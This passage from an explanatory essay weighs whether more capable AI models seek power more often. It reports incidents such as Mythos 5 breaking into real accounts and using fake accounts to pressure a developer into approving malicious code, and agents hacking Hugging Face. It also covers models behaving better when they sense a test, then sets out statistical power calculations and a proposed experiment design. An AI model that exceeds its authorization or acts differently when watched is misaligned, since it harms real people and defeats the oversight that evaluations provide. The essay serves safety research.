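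Anthropic found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. A model that wanted power for its own sake might have kept the stolen passwords after finding the flag, or broken into systems unrelated to it. The absence of such behavior is fair evidence against that motive, though Anthropic was investigating its own product and relied partly on what the models wrote about their reasons. Anthropic has also given the independent evaluator METR access to investigate.

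Capability also doesn't explain which models stopped. An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 broke into other people's accounts, but abandoned the attack once it identified them as real. It continued in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often.

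In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

In a case separate from those four, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that it was a test.

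### Why comparing released models proves little

If the link between capability and power-seeking in AI were as weak as the one between ability and dominance in people, existing studies would have almost no chance of finding it. The number of independent cases needed to detect a correlation r is about:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh r)² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting a real link. The function arctanh stretches the scale of correlations so that chance errors are about the same size everywhere on it. For r = 0.10 it gives 0.1003, so n is (2.80 / 0.1003)² + 3, or about 780. Turned round, the formula gives the weakest correlation that a study of a given size can reliably detect:

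| Independent models | Weakest correlation with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 7 (as in *SysAdmin*) | 0.89 |
| 25 (as in the study by Contreras) | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 780 | 0.10 |

Across the five models in the *SysAdmin* table, completion and power-seeking correlate at 0.80, using the middle of each completion range. This correlation could be misleading because the sample is so small, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from -0.29 to 0.99.

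Running each model thousands of times doesn't help, because it only measures the same few models more precisely. The models also aren't independent. Developers train on much the same text and borrow one another's methods, and Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences grew more alike as capability rose. Suppose we had 780 models in families of ten, and any two models in a family correlated at 0.7 on capability and at 0.7 on power-seeking. They would provide only about as much evidence as 780 / (1 + 9 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 144, independent models.

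Developers also train against the behavior that researchers are trying to measure. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview check the company's reinforcement learning tasks for anything that might reward power-seeking. The model scored none of the tasks it managed to assess above 18 out of 100, and staff reviewed all those above 5. OpenAI designed its test of GPT-6 Astra after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and the fall from 48 percent to zero may reflect how hard the company worked on that one fault. In revisions to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

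More capable models are also better at noticing tests. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent with Opus 5. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, power-seeking could appear to fall with capability in tests even while it rose in ordinary use.

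### Varying capability and training separately

A better study would train its own models instead of comparing those that companies happen to release. It would combine several levels of capability with several kinds of training, so that neither always goes with the other. Here are invented results for how often models take access they don't have permission to use:

| | Light safety training | Heavy safety training |
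|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 10% | 4% |
| More capable model | 25% | 8% |

In both columns, the more capable model seeks power more often. But suppose companies gave their older, weaker models light safety training and their newer, stronger ones heavy safety training. Anyone comparing the released models would see power-seeking fall from 10 to 8 percent and wrongly conclude that capability makes models safer.

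Each cell would need several models trained separately from the start, because a single model might turn out unusually well or badly by chance. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview calls alignment "very sensitive to the details of finetuning". The Qwen3 study had the right layout, with two sizes and three kinds of training, but only one model in each cell.

The tasks should also vary in how much administrator access helps. In some, it would make the job much easier. In others, it would be useless, or a permitted route would work just as well. A model that took the access only where it helped would be seeking power as a means. If it took the access in every task, it might be seeking power for its own sake, or it might just have a bad habit. The researchers could check by asking it to give up the access and seeing whether it did.

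Such an experiment could also use models that differ enormously in capability, which would make an effect much easier to detect than among the closely matched models on sale. But training dozens of models as large as the best commercial ones would be far too expensive, so the researchers would have to use smaller models, and the trend could change at larger sizes.
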